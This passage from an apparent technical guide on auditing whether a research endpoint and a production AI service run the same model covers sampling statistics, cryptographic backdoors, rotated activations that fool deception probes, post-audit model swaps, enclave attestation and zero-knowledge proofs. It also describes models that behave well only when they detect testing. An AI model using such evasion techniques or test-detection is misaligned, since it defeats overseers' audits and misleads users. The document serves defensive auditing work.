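These figures assume that every request covered by the claim is equally likely to be selected and that the auditor can recognise every diverted request they check. The second assumption seldom holds when the substitute model closely resembles the claimed one. Guo and colleagues calculate that an auditor who can recognise only 1% of the diverted requests they check needs about 3,000 checks even when the developer diverts 10% of traffic.

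Correctly served records can also fail their checks. If this happens one time in a thousand, an honest developer has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. The auditor then has to allow a few failures, as in the earlier mismatch tests, and check more records to keep the same statistical power.

Audit-time switching breaks the assumption of random selection. If the checks are the auditor's own live queries and the developer recognises a share *r* of them, the diversion rate among those checks falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *r*). With 1% diversion and 90% recognition, the rate is 0.1%, and 300 checks detect diversion only 25.9% of the time. If the developer recognises every query, no number of checks will detect it. The upper limit on *p* after *n* clean checks becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)), and since the auditor does not know *r*, a clean result sets no useful limit on what other customers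 receive. If the developer leaves diverted requests out of a log, the effect is the same, because the auditor can never select them.

A low diversion rate can still affect many people. If a service handles a billion requests a day, 3,000 clean checks are consistent with a million diverted requests a day. If the developer diverts only requests on one topic, and those are one in 100,000 of all requests, the auditor needs about 300,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one.

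Sampling within the topic is much more efficient. Cankaya suggests that the developer label its committed records so that the verifier can challenge particular kinds. An auditor could then check 300 random records labelled as advice about deception and, if all pass, rule out diversion of more than about 1% of that group. But a dishonest developer could mislabel the diverted records to keep them out of the group. The auditor should therefore choose a search filter after the developer has committed to the records, and run it over the complete log in an isolated environment that keeps the conversations private.

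## What a passed test does not rule out

A passed test means only that the auditor found no mismatch between the two services on the prompts, accounts and days tested. The developer may still use a different model for other prompts, or expose internals that differ from the production model's even though the outputs agree. Even if both services run the same model, that model may be dangerous.

### Triggers that testing cannot find

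Two models can agree on every prompt the auditor sends and still differ on others. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can make the inputs on which the models differ practically impossible to find.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model passes all the bank's accuracy tests, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can work out a tiny change to any application, such as a different last digit in the loan amount, that makes the model approve it.

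The method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer takes an ordinary model *M* and adds a check that treats part of each input as a message *m* and the rest as a possible signature *s*:

- if *s* is a valid signature of *m*, the altered model gives the answer the trainer planted
- otherwise, it gives the same answer as *M*

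The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. These are called one-way functions, and most of modern cryptography also depends on their existence. If they exist, no efficient algorithm that can query both models will find even one input on which they differ. Reading the altered model's weights does not help find such an input either, though it may reveal that the model contains a signature check.

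An auditor who tried a million passwords a day would need about 25 billion years, on average, to guess even a plain 64-bit password. A signature also protects the trainer if somebody sees the trigger in use, because a signature for one message does not work for another.

Goldwasser and colleagues also hid a backdoor from people who can read all the weights and the training data, but only in networks with a single hidden layer of random features. The trainer follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof for one of the two network types assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The proof for the other assumes that nobody can efficiently find a faint pattern planted in random data.

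*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this kind of result to deeper networks. It applies only to networks that start with a fixed random layer that compresses the input, and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The backdoor lets the trainer make two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which is not the same as forcing a chosen answer. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe an earlier construction that covers some language models, but they consider it far from practical. None of these results shows that a trainer could hide a backdoor in an ordinary production language model from someone who can read its weights.

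The black-box result is the relevant one because an auditor at a research endpoint cannot read the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes backdoors by how they get into a model. An outsider who poisons the training data has much less control than the developer, who can edit the weights directly. The developer could also keep the trigger out of the weights by using ordinary code in the production service to check each request for a valid signature and send matching requests to another model.

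A cryptographic trigger is useful to someone who wants secret control over a model and could, for example, put signed text on a web page for a customer's AI agent to read. Such a trigger cannot explain why a model routinely misleads ordinary customers, because they do not have the key. The model must be misleading them on the requests they normally send, so random sampling of committed records can find the behaviour if it is common enough.

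Inspecting the production code would reduce the risk of a trigger outside the model. For triggers inside it, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer prove it ran the agreed procedure with random numbers it did not choose. This would take much more computation than training alone, and it works only if someone else specifies the procedure. They also propose averaging a model's answers over slightly altered inputs, which can disable a trigger even if nobody has found it. For text, the service might paraphrase a document before the model reads it, since changing one character would usually invalidate a signature used as a trigger. But a trainer who knows about the defence can design a trigger to survive it.

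### Models that change after the audit

A developer can also wait until it knows the auditor's queries and then change how the model answers all other queries. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for models that make yes-or-no decisions about people. The auditor measures the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions. The developer can then switch to any model that gives the same answers to the audited queries.

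If the company's models can fit any set of answers, the range of gaps still possible after the audit is

range = 2 − (*s*₁ + *s*₂)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of each group that the auditor tested. The gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the range is 2 before any testing. Testing 10% of each group only reduces it to 1.8. Since the formula depends on how many people the auditor tests and not on which ones, no method of choosing queries does better than random sampling.

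Real models cannot fit every possible set of answers, but Godinot and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for models that can memorise the audited answers and remain accurate elsewhere. They also tested 500 settings of four kinds of model on three datasets, with audits covering 10% of each dataset. Simple linear models left the company little room to manoeuvre on the larger datasets. The most flexible models left it almost the full range on two of the three datasets.

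A large language model is far more flexible than any of these, and could probably memorise a few thousand audit prompts with their answers. But the theorem concerns answers that carry one bit each. An auditor who records log probabilities gets up to 20 numbers for every token, and a retrained model would have to reproduce all of them to within rounding error. Gao and colleagues found that retraining their models on code changed the replies to prompts from Wikipedia, which suggests that such a match is difficult to achieve, though nobody has proved that a determined developer couldn't do it.

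Repeating the original queries would not expose the change, because the new model has to answer them in the same way. The auditor needs fresh prompts for each test. It would help more if the developer committed to the weights before the auditor picked any prompts, provided the auditor could confirm that the service runs those weights.

### Different internals behind the same outputs

A developer can rotate the hidden states without changing any logit if it also applies the opposite rotation to the unembedding matrix. The rotation matters most for probes, which are small detectors that compute a weighted sum of the activations to recognise something such as deception.

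If *R* is the matrix that performs the rotation, the new hidden state is *R h*, the new unembedding matrix is *W R*ᵀ, and the logits are

*z* = (*W R*ᵀ)(*R h*) = *W h*

because *R*ᵀ undoes the rotation. In the toy model from the signature tests, the hidden state (0.6, 0.8) gives the logits (0.6, 0.8, −0.6, −0.8). Turning it by 90 degrees produces the following result:

| | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
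|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Logits | (0.6, 0.8, −0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, 0.8, −0.6, −0.8) |
| Probe from outside, which reads the first coordinate | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Probe fitted to the coordinates shown | 0.6, from the first coordinate | 0.6, from the second coordinate |

If a score above zero indicates deception, the probe from outside flags deception in the original coordinates but not in the rotated ones. A probe fitted at the endpoint uses the second coordinate and gives the original score. The auditor can fit one by running their own labelled examples through the endpoint.

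A developer can also rotate the activations in earlier layers without changing the model's outputs, by rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to them to match. This works in models whose normalization layers only divide a vector by its length, because rotation does not change the length. The developer must first merge any learned scaling factors into the next matrix. The change may be innocent, since some compression methods rotate activations to make them easier to round.

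A rotation would also pass the copying tests, because the endpoint is consistent in its own coordinates. Activation fingerprints stored by the production service would reveal the rotation. If the fingerprint is half the sum of the two coordinates, it is 0.7 for the original state and −0.1 for the rotated one. Without fingerprints, an auditor should trust a probe fitted elsewhere only after it has correctly classified known examples at the endpoint.

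Fitting a new probe does not solve the problem if the developer adds coordinates that the model never uses. Suppose the endpoint reports the hidden state as (0.6, 0.8, *t*) and the next matrix multiplies *t* by zero. The developer could make *t* follow the labels while the auditor fits the probe, then hold it at the "honest" value for the prompts that matter. Copying the whole layer would still reproduce the right logits, because *t* does not affect them.

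To check for this, the auditor can change the activations along the direction the probe reads. If large changes have no effect on later layers or on the model's replies, the probe may be reading something the model does not use. A model served honestly can also contain unused directions, so this result is a reason to distrust the probe but does not prove cheating.

Fine-tuning can also mislead an auditor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any neural network can be rebuilt, with one extra layer and at a similar size, so that it gives the same output for every input but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. An auditor who fine-tuned such a model to bring out dormant abilities would find none, even if the production model had them. However, every gradient would be exactly zero, which an auditor who can read the real gradients would notice immediately.

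### Systems and dates outside the comparison

Customers may reach a model that the test did not cover, even when the developer discloses the switch. *Anthropic Opus 5.5 Cuts Price but Silently Reroutes Agents* (Blake, 2026) describes safety classifiers that can send agents' requests for Claude Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The response names the model that answered and marks the switch, so "silently" overstates the case, but customers who don't check those fields can easily miss the change.

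Safety auditors are especially likely to encounter this kind of routing because they send the risky requests that classifiers are meant to detect. An auditor who ignores the model name may mistake the older model's answers for Opus 5.5's. Discarding the rerouted replies limits the audit's findings to requests that the classifiers allow through. Auditors should report how many requests the service rerouted and test each fallback model separately.

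Changes are harder to find when no response discloses them. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with hidden safeguards, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). The safeguards reduced how much the model could help people working on frontier language models, such as with training pipelines or chip designs. Critics called this "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised two days after the launch. A comparison using prompts about cooking and history would probably have missed these safeguards. An auditor should ask which topics trigger special treatment and sample prompts on each one.

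Filters can also make the deployed system safer than the tested one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the company tested the model's behaviour as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. In those tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. That result is useful for assessing the model, but it does not show how often customers' malicious requests succeed. To measure that, the auditor also has to test the complete production service.

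A finding also goes out of date. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests further testing after major changes to a system, such as a longer context window, web search or the option for customers to fine-tune the model. These changes matter even when the original weights stay the same, because new tools let a model do things it could not do before.

Testing on unannounced dates helps detect temporary changes. If a developer serves another model on 3 days of a 30-day month, a test on one random day has a 10% chance of falling on one of them. Testing on ten random days raises the chance to 72%. The auditor still needs enough queries on each day to recognise the other model. Committed logs are better if they cover the whole month.

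Comparing a research endpoint with a public service leaves out everything the developer does with its models internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint, the version about to go on sale, come too late for some of the most serious risks. A misaligned model might run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or try to corrupt the training of its successor, long before any customer could use it. Apollo cites a recent incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that arose much too early in development for final-checkpoint testing to catch.

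Apollo also argues that many risks depend on the company as much as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors every deployment and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Researchers cannot learn these things from a research endpoint's activations, and testing the released model cannot show what an earlier checkpoint did.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reaches a similar conclusion and recommends continuous assessments inside companies, with detailed reports at least every quarter. These should cover how internal AI agents are monitored, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. The developer could also extend the deployment specification to internal services and commit to logs of their traffic. On-site evaluators could then check whether employees use models the specification leaves out.

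### The same model at both endpoints

Even a perfect comparison shows only that both services run the same model. If that model contains a hidden trigger, both copies contain it, and the comparison correctly passes. The same applies to a model that misleads users only when it detects no signs of testing.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. In May 2026, Apollo Research found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had seen so far.

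A model could mislead users in 2% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 95% of an auditor's prompts as tests, it will mislead the auditor in 0.1% of their conversations. An auditor who sends 500 prompts has a 39% chance of seeing this at least once. Both endpoints will show the same low rate, so comparing them will not reveal the problem.

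With white-box access, an auditor can replay donated customer conversations at the research endpoint, instead of scenarios the auditor wrote, and look for signs of deception in the activations. A passed comparison makes the results more relevant to customers, because if the endpoint and the customer service run the same model with the same prompts, the replay reproduces the activations from the original conversation, apart from rounding.

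The auditor can also suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, as Apollo recommends. If behaviour stays the same, the suppression may have failed, so the auditor should first try it on prompts where the model is known to behave differently when tested. A probe can miss forms of deception absent from the examples used to fit it. Despite these limits, these methods can provide evidence about safety that even a conclusive comparison of the endpoints could not.

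### Wording the finding

The published finding should state which difference the auditor looked for and the smallest one the test could detect. A passed test lets the auditor report that it found no difference, but not that the endpoints run the same model. Apollo used similarly limited wording for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, reporting that it had found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models.

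Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers. An auditor comparing two endpoints can do the same with a claim in the deployment specification, quoting it before giving the result. The auditor also needs permission to publish the limits of the work. OpenAI granted Apollo Research that right for their pilot, and an access agreement for a research endpoint should include it.

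The following examples, with invented figures, run from the weakest finding to the strongest:

1. **Text from a declared account.** "From March 2 to March 6, we sent 200 general-knowledge prompts to the production API through one account known to the developer. We found no difference between the average surprise of the replies and the value the research endpoint predicted. The test had a 90% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 nats per token. The developer could have treated our account differently from others."

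2. **Log probabilities from undisclosed accounts.** "From March 2 to March 27, we sent 1,000 prompts from donated conversations through 20 customer accounts that we did not disclose to the developer. Log probabilities from the two endpoints agreed within the limit we had fixed beforehand. In trials, the test detected average differences of 0.03 nats at least 95% of the time. The finding applies to prompts of this kind, and assumes that the developer did not recognise our accounts."

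3. **Random records from a committed log.** "On April 3, we drew 300 records at random from the developer's committed log for March. The log covered all customer accounts except those whose contracts forbid record-keeping. We replayed every record and found no unexplained mismatch. The smallest change that our test reliably recognised in a single record was compression to 4-bit weights. If the log was complete and accurate, and the replays used the claimed model, we are 95% confident that less than about 1% of the covered requests went to a model at least that different."

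4. **Repeated sampling, including a sensitive topic.** "On six unannounced dates between April and September, we drew a total of 3,000 random records from the committed logs for those months. We also drew 300 records about deception, using a search filter that we chose after the developer had committed to the logs. The logs covered all customer accounts except those whose contracts forbid record-keeping. We found no unexplained mismatch, and the smallest change we could reliably recognise was compression to 4-bit weights. If the logs were complete and accurate, and the replays used the claimed model, we are 95% confident that a model at least that different answered less than about 0.1% of all covered requests and 1% of those about deception. We did not test internal deployments or earlier checkpoints, and we have not assessed whether the model is safe."

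## Binding both endpoints to one model with hardware and cryptography

Even the strongest of these findings depends on the replays having used the claimed model. Hardware and cryptography can replace much of that assumption with evidence. The developer commits to one set of weights, and each endpoint shows that its answers came from those weights. The auditor then checks each endpoint against the commitment instead of against the other endpoint.

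The deployment specification already contains a hash of the weights, but a published hash proves nothing about any particular response. Suppose the developer publishes

*c* = Hash(*W*)

for the weights *W*, and then answers the prompt *x* with other weights, *W*′. The customer receives *y* = *F*(*W*′, *x*), where *F* means running the model. This calculation never uses *c*, so the customer cannot work out from *c* and *y* whether *W*′ is the same as *W*. The developer also has to supply some evidence, π, for which there is a public test:

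Test(*c*, *x*, *y*, π) passes only if *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*)

At the research endpoint, *y* should include the activations and logits as well as the text. If both endpoints supply valid evidence for the same *c*, they ran the same weights on those prompts. The developer could commit to the sanitized model, but it would then have to serve that model to customers too, so the audit's findings would apply to the model customers use.

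To prevent audit-time switching, the evidence has to accompany customers' responses as well as the auditor's. Not every customer needs to check it. If customers' software checks a random 1% of responses and the developer diverts 1,000 requests, the chance that all the diverted ones go unchecked is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

A commitment can also cover more than the weights. *FlashProve-Next* combines the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule in a single published value, so that value comes close to specifying the deployment.

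### How attestation works

Secure hardware can supply the evidence through a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an outsider can find out which software an enclave is running:

1. Measurement: as the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. Changing any layer changes the resulting measurements.
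2. Signing: the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. A key that traces back to these secrets signs the measurements. The manufacturer publishes certificates, so anyone can confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.
3. Checking: the auditor sends a new random number, which the signed report must include, so that the developer cannot reuse an old report. The auditor then verifies the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values.

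The auditor can know which values to expect only with the source code and a reproducible build, which is a way of compiling the code that always produces an identical file. Without a reproducible build, the measurements show only that some fixed program is running. A reproducible build lets anyone rebuild the program and compare values, so one honest person who gets a different value can expose a substitution.

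The weights usually arrive after the enclave has started, so these measurements do not cover them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, have the measured program hash the weights as it loads them. In their protocol, the developer and the auditor send encrypted weights and test questions to an enclave, which runs the audit and publishes a signed record of the model's hash, the audit's hash and the result. Later, a customer's request goes to another enclave. It loads the weights, stops if their hash differs from the one in the record, and returns with each answer

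Sign(Hash(*W*), prompt, response, audit result)

An auditor could adapt this to compare two endpoints. Both would run in enclaves, and the research enclave would also sign a hash of the activations it returned. The auditor would check that both reports contained the same Hash(*W*).

The auditor also has to know what the program does with the weights, because it could hash the right ones and then forward certain prompts to another server. Trask and colleagues suggest that when the developer wants to keep part of the code secret, the enclave can confirm that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. The auditor would still need to rule out a second set of weights inside the enclave.

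### The cost of attestation

Enclaves on recent graphics chips slow a model down only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 with and without this protection:

| Measure | Requests at once | Without enclave | With enclave | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
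| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |

A busy production service resembles the rows with 64 requests, so it would lose little throughput. A research endpoint with few users would lose more, but it has less traffic to slow down.

The Attestable Audits prototype was far more expensive because it ran in Amazon enclaves, which had no graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B in an enclave for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. Running it on the same number of processor cores outside an enclave cost $2.61, and running the 16-bit model on a graphics chip cost $0.12. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper reports this gap as 21.7-fold, but that ratio is for the processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable graphics chips to reduce the overhead to about fivefold, and the measurements by Cai and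 colleagues suggest it could be much lower.

Trask and colleagues have since run a closed commercial model in this way. Google loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave on an H100, and the nonprofit AVERI tested it with prompts that no model had processed before. Google could not see the prompts and AVERI could not see the weights. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the only earlier trial of this kind with a frontier developer used GPT-2 and a published biology dataset as public stand-ins.

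The Gemini pilot protected both sides' secrets, but it did not show that the tested model was the one customers use. The partners set up the enclave for the evaluation and then shut it down. To show that the models match, Google would also have to attest its production service and produce the same hash. The pilot also left gaps that matter more when the developer is the party being checked. AVERI could not inspect all the code, outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

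*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a "glass-box" design that comes closer to a research endpoint. It would run the model in an enclave, give evaluators a standard interface to its internal computations, and control what leaves the enclave so that they cannot extract the weights. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production, but the interface still needs to be built and tested. The overheads above therefore do not include recording and returning activations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes the same gap between possible and existing infrastructure for secure auditing.

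### Trusting the chip maker

Attestation moves the auditor's trust from the developer to the chip maker. If the chip maker mishandles its certification keys or helps the developer cheat, a false report will look genuine. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also secret, so outsiders cannot rebuild them. According to Trask and colleagues, cheating would require the chip maker and the cloud provider to collude, so the guarantees are strong only for someone who considers that unlikely. Collusion is easier when the developer owns the data centre, and the safeguard disappears if the developer also designs the chips.

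Researchers have broken enclaves by measuring side effects of their computation or interfering with their memory. Some attacks require physical access, which a developer has if it runs its own machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that it is unclear how well current systems resist determined attackers and that new chips may be necessary.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same steps on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the manufacturer it trusts. This appeals to an auditor because it makes a false result harder to produce. But the developer bears the risk, since its weights are then only as safe as the weakest enclave.

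Another problem is that this kind of attestation does not extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium, according to *FlashProve-Next*. A developer such as Anthropic, which serves one model on several companies' chips, could therefore attest only part of its traffic. The Gemini pilot also used a single graphics chip, and Trask and colleagues leave to future work the clusters that the largest models need.

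### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For a language model, the statement is

"I know weights *W* such that Hash(*W*) = *c* and *F*(*W*, *x*) = *y*"

The auditor sees *c*, *x*, *y* and the proof, but not *W*. If the proof system is secure, a developer with limited computing power has almost no chance of proving a false statement. The proof can be short and quick to check, even when the computation was very large.

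*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to audit small image classifiers and recommender systems. The developer publishes commitments to its training data and weights, with a proof that the weights came from training on that data. A user then requests a calculation, such as a search for copyrighted material, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it ran the calculation on the committed data and weights. The method keeps the weights secret but reveals the model's architecture.

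A proof for an endpoint must cover everything the auditor relies on. If it covers only the logits for a finished reply, another model could have written the reply, just as with activation fingerprints. So the proof must also cover the rule for choosing tokens, or the auditor must test the choices separately. At the research endpoint, the proof must also cover the reported activations. Proofs built layer by layer, as in *NanoZK* (2026), would suit this because the activations passed between layers are part of the calculation.

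### Why full proofs are slow

These proofs work with whole numbers and a few basic operations, so the developer has to rewrite every step of the model in that form. Division is a simple example. Instead of dividing 17 by 5, the prover supplies the answer 3 and the remainder 2, and proves that

17 = 5 × 3 + 2, with 0 ≤ 2 < 5

A model also uses exponentials and square roots, which are harder to express. Higher precision makes proving slower. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved one training step on a single image, each extra bit of precision nearly doubled the proving time, from 47.5 seconds at the lowest setting to 328.3 seconds with three more bits. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds at every setting.

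For language models, the usual benchmark is zkLLM, a proof system from 2024. *TensorCommitments* reports that zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters, and about 4 seconds to verify the proof. No developer could produce these proofs for every customer, but an auditor can ask for proofs of a random sample after the developer has committed to its traffic. If each of 300 records needs one forward pass, proving them all would take about 67 hours on one machine, which is practical for an occasional audit of a model that size.

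Newer systems are faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites one that proves 86 to 174 generated tokens a minute on a single machine, so a 200-token reply would take about one to two minutes. *Sable* (2026) proved a run of a 64-layer model on about 4,000 tokens in 92 seconds, excluding the one-time work of committing to the weights and compiling the program, but the version that would keep the weights secret does not exist yet.

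*FlashProve-Next* raises a more basic objection to most full proofs, which is that they apply to a version of the model rewritten in whole numbers, whereas production services use floating-point arithmetic. The two versions can choose different tokens when two scores are close or a text is long. An honest developer could not then prove the reply its customer received. Serving the whole-number version would solve this, but the developer would have to change its production system.

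### Cheaper schemes that check part of the computation

A developer can commit to a record of the computation and let the verifier check a random part of it, instead of proving every step. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that follows a random path backwards through the network. The verifier picks one value in the output, checks it against the values that produced it, picks one of those, and continues to the input.

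Suppose a value depends on two earlier values, 2 and 3, and the committed weights are 0.5 and 1. Ignoring the network's other operations, the verifier would compute 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4. If the developer had run a substitute model with weights of 0.5 and 1.2, the recorded value would be 4.6, and the verifier would notice the difference.

On Llama-2-7B, committing to the record took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same machine. The checks also distinguished the chat version from the base version in every test. But the formal guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness, applies only if the developer runs a substantially different model and records its values truthfully. All their attempts to forge a record failed, although they warn that stronger attacks may exist. A lightly sanitized model could also be closer to the original than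 Llama's chat version is to its base version.

If a developer who can forge records alters one value in a layer of 4,096, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching it. The auditor would need to check about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of catching the change. Each path also reveals the weights along it, so checking that many would expose much of the model. The scheme suits a research endpoint in one respect, because the auditor is already allowed to see activations.

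*TensorCommitments* checks selected layers instead of paths. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it added 98.6 milliseconds to an inference that took about 10 seconds, and it detected 96% of the attacks in its tests. When the verifier always checked the same layers, a developer who knew the selection could tamper with the other layers undetected every time, although only 4% of those attempts also changed the output. When the verifier chose layers at random, 20% of attempts escaped detection, and about 11% both escaped detection and changed the output. The method requires the verifier to have the model's weights, which an auditor at a research endpoint does not have.

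*FlashProve-Next* is designed for closed weights and ordinary floating-point services. The production software runs unchanged while small additions record its intermediate values. A separate program later proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation match the committed weights to within rounding error, and that randomly chosen tokens follow the sampling rule.

Its guarantee depends on a public threshold for how much of the computation may be wrong. The default is 50%, so a developer can compute just under half of a response incorrectly without breaching it. Serving a smaller model would exceed the threshold because nearly all the computation would be wrong. A sanitized model that differs in only a few layers might not, because the other layers still apply the committed weights correctly to their inputs. An auditor should therefore ask for a much lower threshold, although reducing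 it to 10% increases the work of proving 6.6 times.

The method is also still slow. Proving a response from Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds, longer than zkLLM took for a model more than ten times as large, though on different hardware and with a different guarantee. The method does not cover log probabilities or sampling settings chosen by the customer. Because it keeps activations secret, a research endpoint would need an extended version that reveals some of them to the auditor.

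| Scheme | What a passed check supports | Main assumptions | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | The service did not run a substantially different model | The developer does not forge the record; the verifier may see some weights | Llama-2-7B: 5.8 ms to commit, 3.4 MB of proof, 12 ms to check |
| *TensorCommitments* | Large errors are unlikely in the layers that the verifier may select | The verifier has the weights; someone ran the one-time setup honestly | Llama 2 13B: 0.97% extra time for the developer, 12 ms to check |
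| *FlashProve-Next* | The developer holds a record with less than the permitted share of errors | Rounding errors stay within the published limits; the cryptography is secure | Qwen3-0.6B: 450 s to prove, 8 MiB of proof |

### Certified on the audit set, different in use

A valid proof can certify a result that does not hold in deployment. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied schemes that prove a model's accuracy or fairness on a fixed set of audit data. They chose training data that produced a model scoring over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on fresh examples of the same kind. The proof was valid and nobody had substituted another model, but the certificate did not apply to the examples that customers would supply.

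The objection also applies to the signed answers in Attestable Audits. Each answer shows that it came from the model that achieved a certain result, but a customer may take that result as a prediction about their own prompts. Binding the endpoints to one set of weights does not help, because the same weights produce both the good result and the bad behaviour.

One defense is to draw the audit prompts only after the developer has committed to the weights. In the example from Luck and colleagues, 20 fresh questions would produce about 6 correct answers instead of nearly 20, so the auditor would notice at once. Keeping the prompts secret helps for the same reason, and the Gemini pilot did so with its unused prompts. Luck and colleagues also define stricter security requirements and present a general protocol, which they prove meets those requirements.

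Proving that training followed the agreed procedure is a weaker reply, because this attack uses manipulated training data, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect against that. Fresh prompts, like any random sample, can still miss rare behaviour.

### Which doubts each method removes

The table below assumes that both endpoints supply evidence with every response and that enough customers check it at random. "Full proof" means a zero-knowledge proof of the whole computation, including the choice of tokens. The last column lists the statistical work the auditor still has to do.

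| Doubt | Attestation | Full proof | Lightweight proof | Cross-check still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit-time switching | Removed, if the hardware is sound and the code cannot call another model | Removed | Reduced; a close relative of the model may pass | Compare outputs for any traffic without evidence, and for close relatives if the proof is lightweight |
| False activations | Removed, if the measured code also returns the activations | Removed, if the proof covers the activations | Reduced, if the developer opens the relevant activations | Copying tests on the layers under study, and tests of whether a probe reads something the model uses |
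| Later updates | A new hash reveals changed weights | A new hash reveals changed weights | A new commitment reveals changed weights, but small unannounced edits may pass | Repeat the safety tests on the new version |
| Unlisted deployments | Not removed | Not removed | Not removed | Sample other products and accounts; inspect internal use on site |
| Triggers | Code inspection can find those outside the weights; those inside remain | Those that call another model fail the proof; those inside the weights remain | Those that call a very different model probably fail; those inside the weights remain | Fresh prompts and random customer records, which can find common triggers but not cryptographic ones |
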